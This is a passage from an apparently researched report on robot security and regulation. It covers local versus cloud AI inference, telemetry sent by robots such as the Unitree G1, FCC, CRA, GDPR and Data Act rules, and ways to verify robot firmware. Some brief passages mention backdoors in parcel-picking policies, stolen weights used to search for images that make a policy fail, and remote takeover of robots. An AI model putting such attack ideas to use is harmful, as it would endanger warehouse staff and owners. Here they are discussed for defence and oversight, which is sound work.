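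The clearest advantage of running models on the robot is that it can keep working when the connection fails. If a warehouse loses its internet connection, a robot with local models can finish its jobs, provided it also has local copies of the map and job list. It can also keep working if its maker closes. In late 2024 Embodied, the American maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, announced that it was shutting down and that the robots would stop working without its cloud service. It later released software that let owners run a replacement server, but owners of other robots could not count on a failing company to do the same.

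A server on site offers most of these benefits but gives attackers a new target. The pickle flaw in LeRobot was in this kind of server. The warehouse's server therefore needs a login and encryption, and it should check the signature on every model it loads. Because one server failure could leave 300 robots holding parcels in the air, the robots also need a safe response to losing the connection, such as lowering the parcel and stopping.

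### Weaker models, copied weights and slower repairs

The main drawback of on-board inference is that it limits how capable the model can be. Jiang and colleagues estimate the highest possible speeds for larger versions of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with 16-bit weights.

| Number of weights | Jetson Thor | B100 data-centre processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19.0 calls a second | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 73.6 |
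| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | 9.6 |

Real systems run slower than estimated. On one consumer processor, carefully tuned software reached 73% to 83% of the estimated speed. Storing weights at 4 bits would help Thor considerably, but some newer designs are still too slow. DreamZero, which predicts video of the future along with the robot's movements, needs to answer in under a second, but Pohland and colleagues found that it took 19 seconds per call on Thor and 6 on an A100.

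A robot that only moves racks and picks up parcels may not need such a model. Going without one matters more for a home robot, which must handle unfamiliar objects and requests. Its maker could run movement control on board and send only difficult planning questions to a server, perhaps with one still picture instead of continuous video.

On-board weights are also easier to steal. Anyone who gains root access, as researchers did on several Unitree robots, can copy an unencrypted model file. A 3.5-gigabyte file takes 28 seconds to copy over a gigabit network. Encryption protects the file while the robot is off, but the robot has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder with full control may be able to read them from memory.

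A competitor with a copy of the model's weights could avoid the cost of training. An attacker could use the copy to search for images that make the policy fail, without the maker noticing. But a laboratory could also use the weights to look for backdoors before the robot enters service, so a maker that keeps them secret prevents this useful testing.

Finally, the maker can correct a remote model faster than a local one. If it discovers a backdoor in the parcel-picking policy, it can replace the weights on its servers within minutes. With local models, it has to update all 2,000 robots, including those that are switched off or whose owners have postponed the update. SharkNinja's cloud repair had the same advantage.

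The maker's ability to change a model on its server quickly is also a danger if the maker is hostile or careless. The warehouse can't veto these changes as it can updates to the robot, and its staff may not notice them. For movement policies, that seems a good reason to run the model on the robot and accept slower repairs, because the warehouse can switch off a faulty arm while it waits.

### Whether US restrictions favour local AI

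In October 2026 The Robot Report, a trade publication, argued that the US restrictions on foreign-produced robots could speed up the move to local AI. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) summarises the argument that buyers will ask where a robot's data goes as well as where the robot was built, and that a machine in a fixed environment can manage with a small, specialised model. According to the summary, the article gives no adoption figures, and companies already wanted local inference for speed and reliability.

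This is plausible as a prediction about buyers but wrong as a reading of the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the definition of a restricted robot covers software "running either locally or remotely", including model weights, that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. Moving the parcel policy from a server to the arm would therefore not take a foreign-produced robot off the Covered List.

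Local inference could also indirectly help a robot fall outside the definition, which requires a restricted robot to contain a component capable of a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. A robot with only a slower link would not meet the definition as Steptoe gives it, but it would have to run its own vision models, because even the most compressed video in the tape test needed more than 30 times the 200-kilobit threshold. It could still receive job assignments, but a 3.5-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours to download, so a technician would have to bring updates on a USB stick. Limiting an ordinary Wi-Fi chip in software might not be enough, because the definition is based on the speed the component is capable of.

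A maker can also apply for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a device or class of devices from the list. The application requirements that Steptoe lists include a bill of materials, the origin of the software and the companies responsible for updates, but not where inference runs. The International Federation of Robotics says applicants should also expect to describe their software architecture and cybersecurity controls, so a maker could cite local inference in its favour. This may not help much, because K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) suggests that past security flaws could make the reviewing agencies sceptical of assurances about a product's architecture.

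The FCC notice (2026) cites the risks of surveillance, remote takeover and dependence on foreign supply chains. Running models on the robot reduces the risk of surveillance. It does little to prevent a takeover while the maker can still send updates, and nothing to reduce dependence on foreign parts.

In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The ban would depend on who produced the robot, so it would apply whether the models ran on board or on a remote server.

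EU law gives makers somewhat more reason to choose local inference but does not require it. The CRA requires them to process only the data a product needs and to keep its essential functions available after an incident. Both are easier if the models run on the robot. A maker that moves the parcel policy on board also has one less remote service to include in its CRA assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to show which software a robot needs for safe operation, which is also easier if none of that software is on a remote server.

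A buyer can ask for more than either legal system requires. The purchase contract could list the tasks a robot must complete without an internet connection and state how long it must be able to work offline. Before paying, the buyer could test this by disconnecting the warehouse from the internet for a full shift and counting the jobs the robots finish.

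## What data leaves the robot

A robot that can work through a shift without the internet may still send its maker a lot of data once it reconnects. The maker needs some of this data to detect a failing motor, and may want much more to improve its products. The owner has to find out what the robot sends, block what they can, and agree by contract what the maker may do with the rest.

### From battery readings to video

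The table shows the estimated amount of data one warehouse robot could send in an eight-hour shift, assuming each camera's video is compressed to 5 megabits a second. One camera streaming for the whole shift produces 5 × 28,800 ÷ 8 = 18,000 megabytes, or 18 gigabytes.

| Kind of data | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Health telemetry | Battery, motor temperatures and faults: 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes | 0.4 MB |
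| Map | A floor of 100 by 100 metres, with one byte for each 5-centimetre square | 4 MB |
| Crash log | The last minute from two cameras | 75 MB |
| Voice | One microphone at 24 kilobits a second, all shift | 86 MB |
| Remote-operator session | Ten minutes of video from one camera while a person steers | 375 MB |
| Training data | 50 failed grasps, each with 20 seconds from two cameras | 1.25 GB |
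| Video | One camera, all shift | 18 GB |

The size of a data set is a poor indication of how sensitive it is. The map is tiny, but it would show a competitor how the warehouse is laid out. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, points out that even motor and movement data can reveal working routines if someone collects it for long enough.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, describes two kinds of data that can leave its four-legged inspection robot. Spot sends "performance metrics" automatically whenever it is online. They include the serial number, the distance walked, the number of falls and an outline of its maps, but no images, audio or detailed laser scans. Owners of the Enterprise version can switch the metrics off, but owners of the Explorer version cannot. "Service logs" contain raw sensor data and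 may include images and audio unless the owner has disabled image logging. The owner decides whether to send them automatically, on request or not at all. Boston Dynamics processes both kinds of data in the United States. It deletes service logs six months after upload if it no longer needs them, but sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps the metrics.

Remote-operator sessions are easy to overlook because the owner starts them. Sabouri notes that when someone steers a robot through a web browser, the video and commands may pass through the maker's servers. Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, used another company's tunnel service for remote access. In September 2025 Unitree acknowledged that hackers had obtained the service's management key, which let them control customers' robots and watch their video, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*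 (2025). Unitree said no later series had used the service.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

The best-documented measurement of a robot's telemetry comes from a G1 humanoid that Alias Robotics took apart. Encryption normally hides this data from anyone watching the network, so Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, recorded it on the robot itself. He attached a probe to the function that programs call to send encrypted data, and captured each message just before the function encrypted it.

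A ten-minute recording from 9 September 2025 contained messages of about 4.5 kilobytes with the voltage of each battery cell, the robot's tilt, its joint positions and temperatures, the programs running, and processor and memory use. The robot was set to report every 300 seconds. Two programs, one for the robot's state and one for updates, connected within five seconds of start-up and reconnected automatically after any interruption. According to the paper, the servers are in China, and the robot gave no notice and offered no way to opt out.

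The paper's figures for volume do not agree with each other. It gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second for the two servers, which would be enough for low-quality video. But it also gives the bytes sent in those ten minutes, 187,378 to one server and 27,301 to the other:

(187,378 + 27,301) × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,900 bits a second

That is about 31 megabytes a day. The higher figures probably describe the connection's speed during short bursts, not the average. An average of 2.9 kilobits a second is far too little for video, and too little for continuous speech with ordinary compression. A transcript would fit easily, since speech at 150 words a minute needs only about 120 bits a second as text. At one every five minutes, the state reports account for less than a tenth of the bytes sent to the main server. Either the connection also carried something else, or the robot reported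 more often than its setting implies.

The paper's summary lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. But in a shorter account of the same work in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find microphone, camera and laser data circulating inside the robot, along with software for streaming video to the cloud. They also found a separate connection from the robot's chat program to a third server, which the byte counts leave out and which could have carried conversations. Buyers have good reason to ask about these capabilities, but nobody has published a recording of the G1 sending sound or pictures to Unitree without the owner's knowledge.

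Neither paper shows what happened to the data after it arrived. The argument that Chinese authorities could obtain it rests on Chinese law, not on any known case. Alias Robotics sells the kind of AI security tools that both papers recommend.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and connect only when the customer sets this up. According to Pandaily, the company said that a connected robot sends basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region, and that it collects nothing private or sensitive without consent. Most of this fits the recording if "health status" includes every joint and running program, but the server locations do not match. The robot's settings contain one address for China and another for everywhere else, so the location may depend on where a robot is set up. The paper reports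 finding no privacy policy, but Unitree has published one for its Unitree Go app, which may not cover everything the robot sends by itself.

A year later, in September 2026, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reported that no independent audit had settled the dispute. A ten-minute recording of one robot on one firmware version is weak evidence about a whole product line, and anyone with a G1 and root access could gather better data.

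### Measuring and limiting the flows

An owner without root access can still make a packet capture, a recording of the traffic between the robot and the network. A router between the robot and the internet notes the time, size and destination of every packet. For the warehouse robot, the procedure could be:

1. Put the robot on a separate network with no route to the company's other computers, so that all its traffic passes through one firewall.
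2. Start recording before switching the robot on for the first time. Continue for at least a week, and include an update and a deliberate fault.
3. Add up the bytes sent to each destination and ask the maker to explain each one.
4. Set the firewall to block everything, then permit only the destinations that the robot needs for its work.
5. Repeat the recording after each update, and have the firewall report any attempt to reach a new address.

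CIIRC recommends much the same, including the capture at first start. It also suggests routing permitted traffic through an intermediate server that requires a login and keeps a record. Mayoral-Vilches advises blocking the range of 65,536 addresses that contains the G1's telemetry servers. That block stops working if the maker moves its servers outside that range. A list of permitted destinations would still work, because it blocks every address not on the list.

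Such a list cannot separate two kinds of data that go to the same place. In one of the G1 paper's listings, the update and telemetry programs connect to the same address and port, so a firewall that blocks the telemetry also blocks the patches. The owner could open the connection only for updates, or limit how much the robot may upload. A limit of 50 megabytes a day would allow health telemetry but only 80 seconds of video from one camera. It would also allow 250 compressed photographs of 200 kilobytes each, so it reduces how much data could leak but does not prevent leaks.

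Proving that a robot does *not* send something is much harder, because a capture of encrypted traffic shows sizes and times but not contents. A company can decrypt its own office traffic by having its computers trust a certificate that it controls, but a well-designed robot will reject that certificate as it would an attacker's, so the owner can't inspect the robot's traffic this way. Owners of Spot can read its performance metrics but not its service logs, which only Boston Dynamics can decrypt.

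A robot can also store data and upload it later. A transcript of eight hours of continuous speech is about 0.4 megabytes, so a robot could store 250 shifts' worth in roughly 100 megabytes and send it all with a crash log. A network capture that ended the day before the upload would show nothing unusual. Some delayed uploads are routine. Spot can work without the internet, but Boston Dynamics requires owners to connect their tablet to the robot from time to time, and the tablet uploads the robot's diagnostic data when it next goes online. A firewall that monitors only the robot's network traffic would miss that upload, along with anything a robot sends over its own mobile connection.

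The surest protection is to keep the robot and every device that communicates with it offline, but the owner then loses remote support and automatic patches. Disabling the telemetry inside the robot is rarely practical. On the G1, a supervising program restarts any service that the owner stops, and encryption protects the settings that contain the server addresses. According to CIIRC, unauthorised modification also voids the warranty.

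In 2025 the owner of a robot vacuum alleged in a blog post that the manufacturer had disabled it remotely because he had blocked its telemetry. corbet quoted the post on the Linux kernel project's social network. The allegation is possible but unproven. It depends on how the owner read a line in the vacuum's log, and a vacuum that stopped because it couldn't reach its server would look much the same from outside. The cause matters less to a buyer than whether the robot keeps working, so the offline test before purchase should include several days with the telemetry blocked and everything else working.

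### Laws on robot data

Four sets of rules could apply to the same robot, depending on where it works and where its maker is based. They have different aims, and a maker that complies with one may still break another.

| Rules | Data covered | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anything about identifiable people, such as faces and voices | Have a legal basis for each use, inform people, collect only what is necessary, and protect data that leaves the EU |
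| EU Data Act | Data from the robot's use, personal or not | Give the owner access, and use non-personal data only as the contract allows |
| US Data Security Program | Large sets of sensitive data about Americans, and some government-related data | Keep it from companies tied to "countries of concern", or meet security and audit rules |
| China's export rules | Personal data and "important data" collected in China | File a contract, obtain certification or pass a government assessment before export |

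Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides how the data is used. If the maker stores camera pictures only to run the warehouse's robots, the warehouse is mainly responsible and the maker works on its instructions. If the maker also uses the pictures for its own purposes, it needs its own legal basis and has to inform the people in them. Allowing engineers outside the EU to view pictures stored in the EU also counts as a transfer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allege that the G1 breaches the rules on legal basis and information. The allegation is plausible for a robot in a home, where battery and movement data relate to an identifiable owner, but no authority has ruled on it.

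The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, with some exceptions, according to data-act-law.eu's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 Data Act*. Before the sale, the seller must tell the buyer what type of data the robot can generate and roughly how much, whether it generates data continuously, and whether it stores the data on board or on a server. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the owner can obtain the data free of charge, in real time where feasible, and have it sent to another company, such as an independent repair firm. The maker may not use non-personal data to work out the owner's finances or production methods in a way that harms the owner's position in the market. Small companies are largely exempt.

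These rights do not let the warehouse demand pictures of its own staff unless it has a legal basis under the GDPR. The maker also does not have to hand over data that the design does not store or transmit outside the component or the product, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. The owner therefore has no right to readings that the motor controller uses and discards a thousand times a second. The Digital Omnibus, which has not become law, would amend both EU laws, including the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

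The US programme protects national security, not privacy. Its rules, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls "effectively export controls", took effect on 8 April 2025. They restrict access to data by countries of concern, including China and Russia, and by companies under their control. The thresholds most relevant to robots are precise location data on more than 1,000 US devices and biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people, both listed in *DOJ and CISA Issue New National Security Program*. Ordinary video of workers probably doesn't count as biometric unless someone uses it to recognise them.

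Selling such data to a covered company is forbidden. According to PolicyRisk, supply, employment and investment agreements that give a covered company access to the data are legal if the US party takes prescribed security measures, runs a compliance programme and has it audited every year. An American robot maker that hired a Chinese firm to analyse its fleet's location data would have to meet all these conditions.

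The definition in ReadRegs' *Title 28* leaves a gap because it adds up transactions over 12 months only when they are between the same US party and the same foreign party. Suppose a Chinese maker has 2,000 robots in the US, and no customer owns more than 300. Each customer stays below the threshold, although the maker receives the location of all 2,000. If the maker's US subsidiary instead collected the data and shared it with its parent, the 2,000 robots would exceed the threshold.

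China's rules apply to data leaving China, so they affect a foreign maker with customers there but don't restrict the data a Chinese maker brings in from robots abroad. Since 2024 the required procedure has depended on how many people's data a company exports in a calendar year. Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people is generally exempt. Above that number the maker must file a standard contract or obtain certification, and above a million it must pass a security assessment by the internet regulator. Sensitive data, such as face-recognition templates, requires a contract or certification even for one person, and an assessment above 10,000 people. "Important data", a category that can include detailed maps of sensitive sites, always requires the assessment.

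### South Korea's inspection of robot vacuums

In 2025 South Korea's consumer agency and internet security agency tested six robot vacuums, from Samsung, LG, Narwal, Dreame, Roborock and Ecovacs. Asia Business Daily's *Some Robot Vacuum Cleaners Pose Privacy Invasion and Personal Information Leakage Risks* reports that the inspectors checked 40 items, covering the phone app, the maker's update and privacy policies, and the device itself.

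An attacker could remotely switch on the camera of Dreame's X50 Ultra, and could open photographs taken by the Narwal and Ecovacs models without any verification, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025) notes that some of the Chinese models had been sold with slogans such as "Top-tier security". The agencies told the makers to correct the flaws at once, and the makers did, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*. Samsung and LG scored higher overall, but the inspectors found inadequate firmware settings on all six models and recommended improvements to every maker.

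Inspection produced repairs faster than most of the laws above are likely to. But it mainly tested whether strangers could get at the data, so a vacuum could pass while sending its maker far more than it needs. Asia Business Daily's *Ongoing Data Leak Controversy* reports that South Korea's privacy regulator announced a separate check of how the main brands collect and use personal data. To satisfy both agencies, a maker selling there has to secure the camera and justify what its pictures are used for.

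### Contracts to train shared models

Robot makers increasingly want customers' data to train models that they then supply to all their customers. Stapp (2026), in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, warns industrial buyers that once a site's data has gone into a shared model, there is no straightforward way to measure its contribution or remove it. If a warehouse cancels its contract, the maker can delete its recordings of failed grasps, but the weights trained on them stay in use, perhaps at a competitor's warehouse.

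Makers have a good argument for pooling data. Suppose a robot meets a person lying on the floor once in ten years. A shop with two robots would record one such event every five years, while a fleet of 2,000 would record about 200 a year. A people detector trained on the whole fleet's data should handle that situation better, and the shop benefits from recordings made elsewhere. The argument is weaker for data that reveals how a customer packs its goods or arranges its racks, because sharing it helps the customer's rivals more than it improves safety.

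The Data Act leaves much of this to the contract. It requires the owner's agreement before the maker uses non-personal data, but a broad licence in the standard terms could provide that agreement. Stapp notes that such laws affect access to data but often leave the model under the vendor's control. He advises buyers to settle separately who has rights to the source data, to training, to models adapted to the site, and to their use in operation. For the warehouse, that could mean four clauses:

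- The maker may use recordings to repair the warehouse's robots, but needs separate permission to train shared models.
- The robot blurs faces and removes labels before it uploads anything for training.
- The maker keeps a list of the recordings used for each model version, so that it can leave them out of the next one.
- The warehouse may go on using the policy adapted to its site after the contract ends.

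The first clause matters because makers often combine the two purposes. Boston Dynamics uses Spot's service logs both to solve customers' problems and to improve its products, so a customer who sends a log to get a fault repaired also contributes to product development. The third clause is easy to promise but takes a lot of work to carry out, since leaving out one customer's recordings means retraining and retesting the model. It would be reasonable for a maker to wait until the next scheduled version to do this.

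Large buyers already negotiate such terms, according to Stapp, but a shop with two robots will have to accept the standard ones. Customers also cannot sign away their workers' rights. The maker still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to train on recordings that show identifiable people in the EU, whatever the warehouse has agreed to.

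## How an outsider can check what a robot runs

A warehouse can write limits on software and data into its purchase contract, but it then has to check whether the maker complies. A buyer or regulator usually sees only paperwork, such as a component list, a declaration of conformity or a test report. This paperwork describes the software the maker meant to ship. The robot may run something else because of a mistake, a later update or deception.

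An inspector can narrow that gap with four technical checks: comparing the robot's firmware with its SBOM, rebuilding the software from source, looking up the release in a public log, and having the hardware produce a signed report of what it has loaded.

### Comparing the firmware with the SBOM

The inspector first needs a copy of the robot's software. Some makers offer update files for download, and a technician can often open the case and read the memory chip. The chip is the better source because it holds the software installed on that particular robot. The inspector then runs an SBOM tool on the copy and compares the result with the maker's SBOM.

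A component in the image but not in the SBOM may have flaws that nobody is tracking. A listed component missing from the image suggests that the SBOM belongs to another version. On the warehouse robot, the search might well find the text "libframe 2.4.1" inside the label reader, whose contents the maker marked as unknown.

This check is better at proving that a component is present than that it is absent, because a supplier can strip names and version numbers from a program. Encryption can block the inspection entirely unless the maker hands over the key or protects it poorly, as Unitree did. Hashes are also of limited help because an SBOM often gives the hash of a package as the maker downloaded it, while the robot stores the unpacked files, which have different hashes.

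*WIP* (2026), by Shimamoto, Uekawa and colleagues at Okayama University and the Japanese telecoms company NTT, proposes that the device itself make the comparison. Their system takes the location and hash of every program from the SBOM. Before starting any program, the Linux kernel hashes the file and looks for a match. "Audit mode" records unlisted programs but lets them run, while "deny mode" blocks them.

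The prototype let listed programs run, blocked the others and kept the records. Starting a very small program took 2.42 milliseconds on average without the check and 2.49 with it. The published maximum delay of 0.14 milliseconds, or about 6%, is the difference between the slowest result with the check and the fastest without it. Lengthening the list from one entry to 475,953 made no clear difference.

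These figures come from a virtual machine on a PC processor, not from a robot, and the prototype monitored only one folder. Hashing takes longer for bigger files. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 200-megabyte program would take 0.4 seconds, which is tolerable for a robot that starts most of its programs once a day. Shimamoto and colleagues have not yet measured how well the system stops attacks.

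Audit mode is more useful to an inspector than deny mode, because the warehouse robot could work a full shift while the system recorded every unlisted program that started. Deny mode would stop malware that an intruder had copied onto the disk. It would not stop the attack that uses the malformed picture, because the attacker's commands would run inside the label reader, which is a listed program. The system also checks only programs, so it would not detect altered model weights.

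The check depends heavily on where the SBOM came from. The shortened list shown earlier contains no file locations or hashes. The team made its own list by scanning the test folder, but with a list made that way, any file already in the folder passes the check, including malware.

### Rebuilding the software from source

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. For version 7.3.1 of the robot's software, the maker would give a laboratory the source, the exact compiler versions and the build instructions. The laboratory would then build the image and compare its hash with that of the maker's image, leaving out the signature.

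Ordinary builds fail this test for mundane reasons. The compiler may write the time or the name of the programmer's folder into the file, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. A maker can fix these problems one by one, and afterwards the comparison takes little more than computer time.

A match shows that the image was built from that source, so the check would detect changes an intruder made to the image on the maker's build server. A match does not show that the source is harmless. It also does not show what closed motor firmware does, because the laboratory copies the finished binary into its image just as the maker did, and the hashes match whatever the binary contains.

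Model weights are even harder to reproduce. Training runs on many processors, and the order in which they add numbers can vary. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and such differences grow over millions of training steps. A laboratory that retrained the parcel-picking policy would probably get a different file that behaved similarly, so it would have to compare the behaviour of the two policies instead of their hashes.

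### Public logs of releases

A maker could show a clean version of its software to the laboratory and send a different one, with an equally valid signature, to a single warehouse. A public log makes that harder to hide. The maker enters the hash of every release, and its robots install an image only with proof that the hash is in the log. Google publishes such a log for the system images of its Pixel phones.

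The proof is small because the log is a hash tree, and the log's operator signs the tree's top value. To check one entry among a million, the robot needs about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes.

The log records a harmful release but does not prevent it, and someone still has to notice the entry. Since nobody can tell from a hash alone what the file contained, makers should also deposit the files, at least with a laboratory. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to the robot and another to everyone else. The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the log's top value as well, and to have robots reject any value that lacks their signatures.

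### Asking the hardware

Attestation is a signed report from a device's hardware stating which software it has loaded. It lets someone outside the robot learn what started, whereas secure boot controls which software may start. As the robot starts, each stage hashes the next before running it and passes the hash to a security chip, which combines every hash into a single stored value.

In a toy version, the chip multiplies the stored value by 5, adds the new hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The value starts at 0, and the hashes of the bootloader, operating system and containers are 14, 9 and 20.

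- Bootloader: 0 × 5 + 14 = 14.
- Operating system: 14 × 5 + 9 = 79, which leaves 13.
- Containers: 13 × 5 + 20 = 85, which leaves 19.

If someone alters the bootloader so that its hash becomes 15, the later values become 18 and 11. The altered bootloader cannot erase its own hash, because the chip recorded it before the bootloader ran. On a real chip, which uses a function such as SHA-256, the bootloader also cannot compute a further input that restores the expected value.

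The inspector sends the robot a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an old report. The inspector checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate and compares the value with the one the published release should produce.

A break-in after start-up does not show up in the chip's report. A flaw in the chip can also make the report false, as the Caliptra case showed. A modified robot could also forward the inspector's request to an unmodified robot and return that robot's answer, so the inspector needs a record of which chip belongs to which robot.

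The checks are strongest when combined. If a laboratory rebuilds version 7.3.1, finds the same hash in the public log and receives a matching report from the robot's chip, it knows which source code produced the software that the robot loaded at startup.

### What stays unchecked on the warehouse robot

| Part | What the checks can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, ROS 2 and the maker's containers | Which source they came from, and that the robot loaded them | What an intruder did after start-up |
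| Label reader | That it is the file its supplier delivered | Which libraries it contains, if the supplier removed their names |
| Motor controllers | The version number each one reports | Whether the report is true, since a controller without a root of trust can send any number |
| Camera, battery and Wi-Fi chips | Often nothing | Which firmware they run |
| Parcel-picking policy | That the weights are the ones a laboratory tested | How the arm behaves in scenes outside the test |
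| Cloud service | Nothing, from the robot's side | What the maker runs there today |

Small processors are the most awkward gap in these checks, because a robot's maker may not know that a battery pack it buys contains one. The motor controllers matter more than the battery pack, and a buyer could require drives that can attest to their own firmware.

This method fails if the weights change in use. Suppose each arm adjusts its policy overnight from the day's grasps. After a week, 300 robots have 300 different files, none of which matches a published hash. The inspector could still confirm the original weights and the training program, but the laboratory's test results would no longer apply. A sensible compromise is to freeze the tested weights and confine learning to a small file of settings, such as the grip force for each type of parcel, with limits that the robot cannot change.

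### Who assesses a robot under the CRA

The CRA relies mainly on paperwork. Before selling a product, the maker must show that it meets the CRA's security requirements, and the product's class determines whether a third party must also check it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The table is based on the text on EUR-Lex.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses |
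|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything not on the law's lists | The maker |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, home security cameras | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | A notified body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

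The lists do not mention robots. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) explains that the class depends on the core functionality of the whole product. A smartphone, for example, contains an operating system but does not generally count as one. By the same reasoning, the warehouse robot and most other robots are default products.

Some home robots could fall into class I. A machine sold to patrol a house and film intruders resembles a home security camera, and one that answers spoken requests and controls the lights resembles a virtual assistant. According to Orrick, promotional material counts as well as technical documents under the Commission's guidance. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says a product has only one core functionality. A vacuum with a camera can therefore probably stay in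 the default class if its main purpose is cleaning, and even SharkNinja could then assess its own vacuums.

In a self-assessment, the maker writes the technical documentation, declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies, and attaches the CE mark. Under the most common alternative, a notified body studies the design, tests samples and checks them against the documentation. That check is the closest the law comes to a firmware comparison. The body also periodically audits how the maker handles vulnerabilities. The CRA's security requirements do not mention reproducible builds, public logs or attestation.

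The assessment also covers the cloud software that the CRA treats as part of the robot. The European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026 excludes the servers' hardware and the analysis of telemetry collected purely for statistics or product development, but a maker would still have to consider whether the connection itself creates a risk.

### Standards in late 2026

A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, which can be some time after the standard is published.

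*CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026), an August list from the German standards body DKE, shows three general standards in preparation, one each on risk management, security requirements and handling vulnerabilities. It includes separate projects for products such as browsers, routers and toys, but none for robots. In July the Commission proposed delaying the 2026 drafting deadlines by two months without changing the dates in the law, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

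The risk-management standard is the furthest along of those whose progress is public. Applus+ Laboratories, a testing company, expected it to be published in November 2026. *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, gave a date of 28 February 2027. The standard on security requirements, which would give a robot maker the most guidance on what to build, was still in development.

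The delay affects class I products most, because without a standard their makers must go to a notified body. Makers of default products can still assess their own products, but they must interpret the law themselves. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes from June, mentions plans for a second request to the standards bodies that would cover products outside the lists. Participants also warned that competition for notified bodies could increase, partly because some makers of default products may want an outside assessment.

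Industrial buyers already use IEC 62443, a family of security standards for automation systems. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops its products, part 4-2 covers the technical features of components, and part 3-3 covers whole systems. DKE lists amended versions of all three as support for the EU's industrial standards. VicOne, which sells compliance software, correctly notes in *FCC, CRA, and IEC 62443* that the family is not law and that following it does not automatically establish compliance with the CRA. A part 4-1 certificate is evidence that a company has a careful development process, but it does not show what a particular robot runs.

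The safety standards for walking robots, including ISO 25785-1, are also still unpublished. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique. Which standard applies depends on the robot's job, so a humanoid may need one assessment for a production line and another for a hotel lobby.

### Documents, test purchases and fines

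Market surveillance authorities can see far more than buyers can. If they make a reasoned request, they can obtain the data they need to assess how a robot is designed and produced and how its vulnerabilities are handled, including the maker's internal documents. The article that grants this access does not mention source code, but the law's confidentiality rules do, which suggests that authorities may sometimes hold it.

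Authorities must also carry out "sweeps", coordinated checks of one kind of product in several countries, and may buy the products under a cover identity, which prevents a maker from preparing a special robot for inspection. An authority could extract the firmware from a robot bought this way and compare it with the SBOM. If a robot fails to comply, the authority can order a correction, a withdrawal from sale or a recall.

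A buyer has none of these powers. Even a notified body that has examined the robot may release its evaluation report only with the maker's agreement. Before signing the purchase contract, the warehouse should therefore ask for the report and for the right to have a laboratory of its choice repeat the technical checks.

A maker that fails the security requirements or neglects to report an exploited flaw faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% for refusing an authority access to documents, and €5 million or 1% for giving it false or incomplete information. A maker might therefore prefer to mislead the authority than to refuse it access, although the facts it conceals could bring the largest of the three fines.

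The law's article on fines is not among the parts that apply early, so on a plain reading, authorities cannot use it before 11 December 2027, even against a maker that has ignored the reporting duty since September 2026.

### Small makers, volunteers and the value of a test

Outside assessment is most expensive per robot for companies that sell few robots. If a laboratory charged €50,000, a maker that sold 2,000 robots would pay €25 for each, and one that sold 50 would pay €1,000. A maker with a certificate from a notified body also needs further approval for changes that may affect compliance, so the burden recurs. A small company might therefore update its software less often.

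The law makes some allowance for smaller companies. Notified bodies must charge them reduced fees, and the smallest companies may use a simplified form for their documentation. Micro and small enterprises are also exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. These measures help, but they don't provide staff. According to European Commission minutes, ENISA's survey of smaller companies found that readiness varied most consistently with company size and was weakest in responding to incidents and supporting products over their lifetime.

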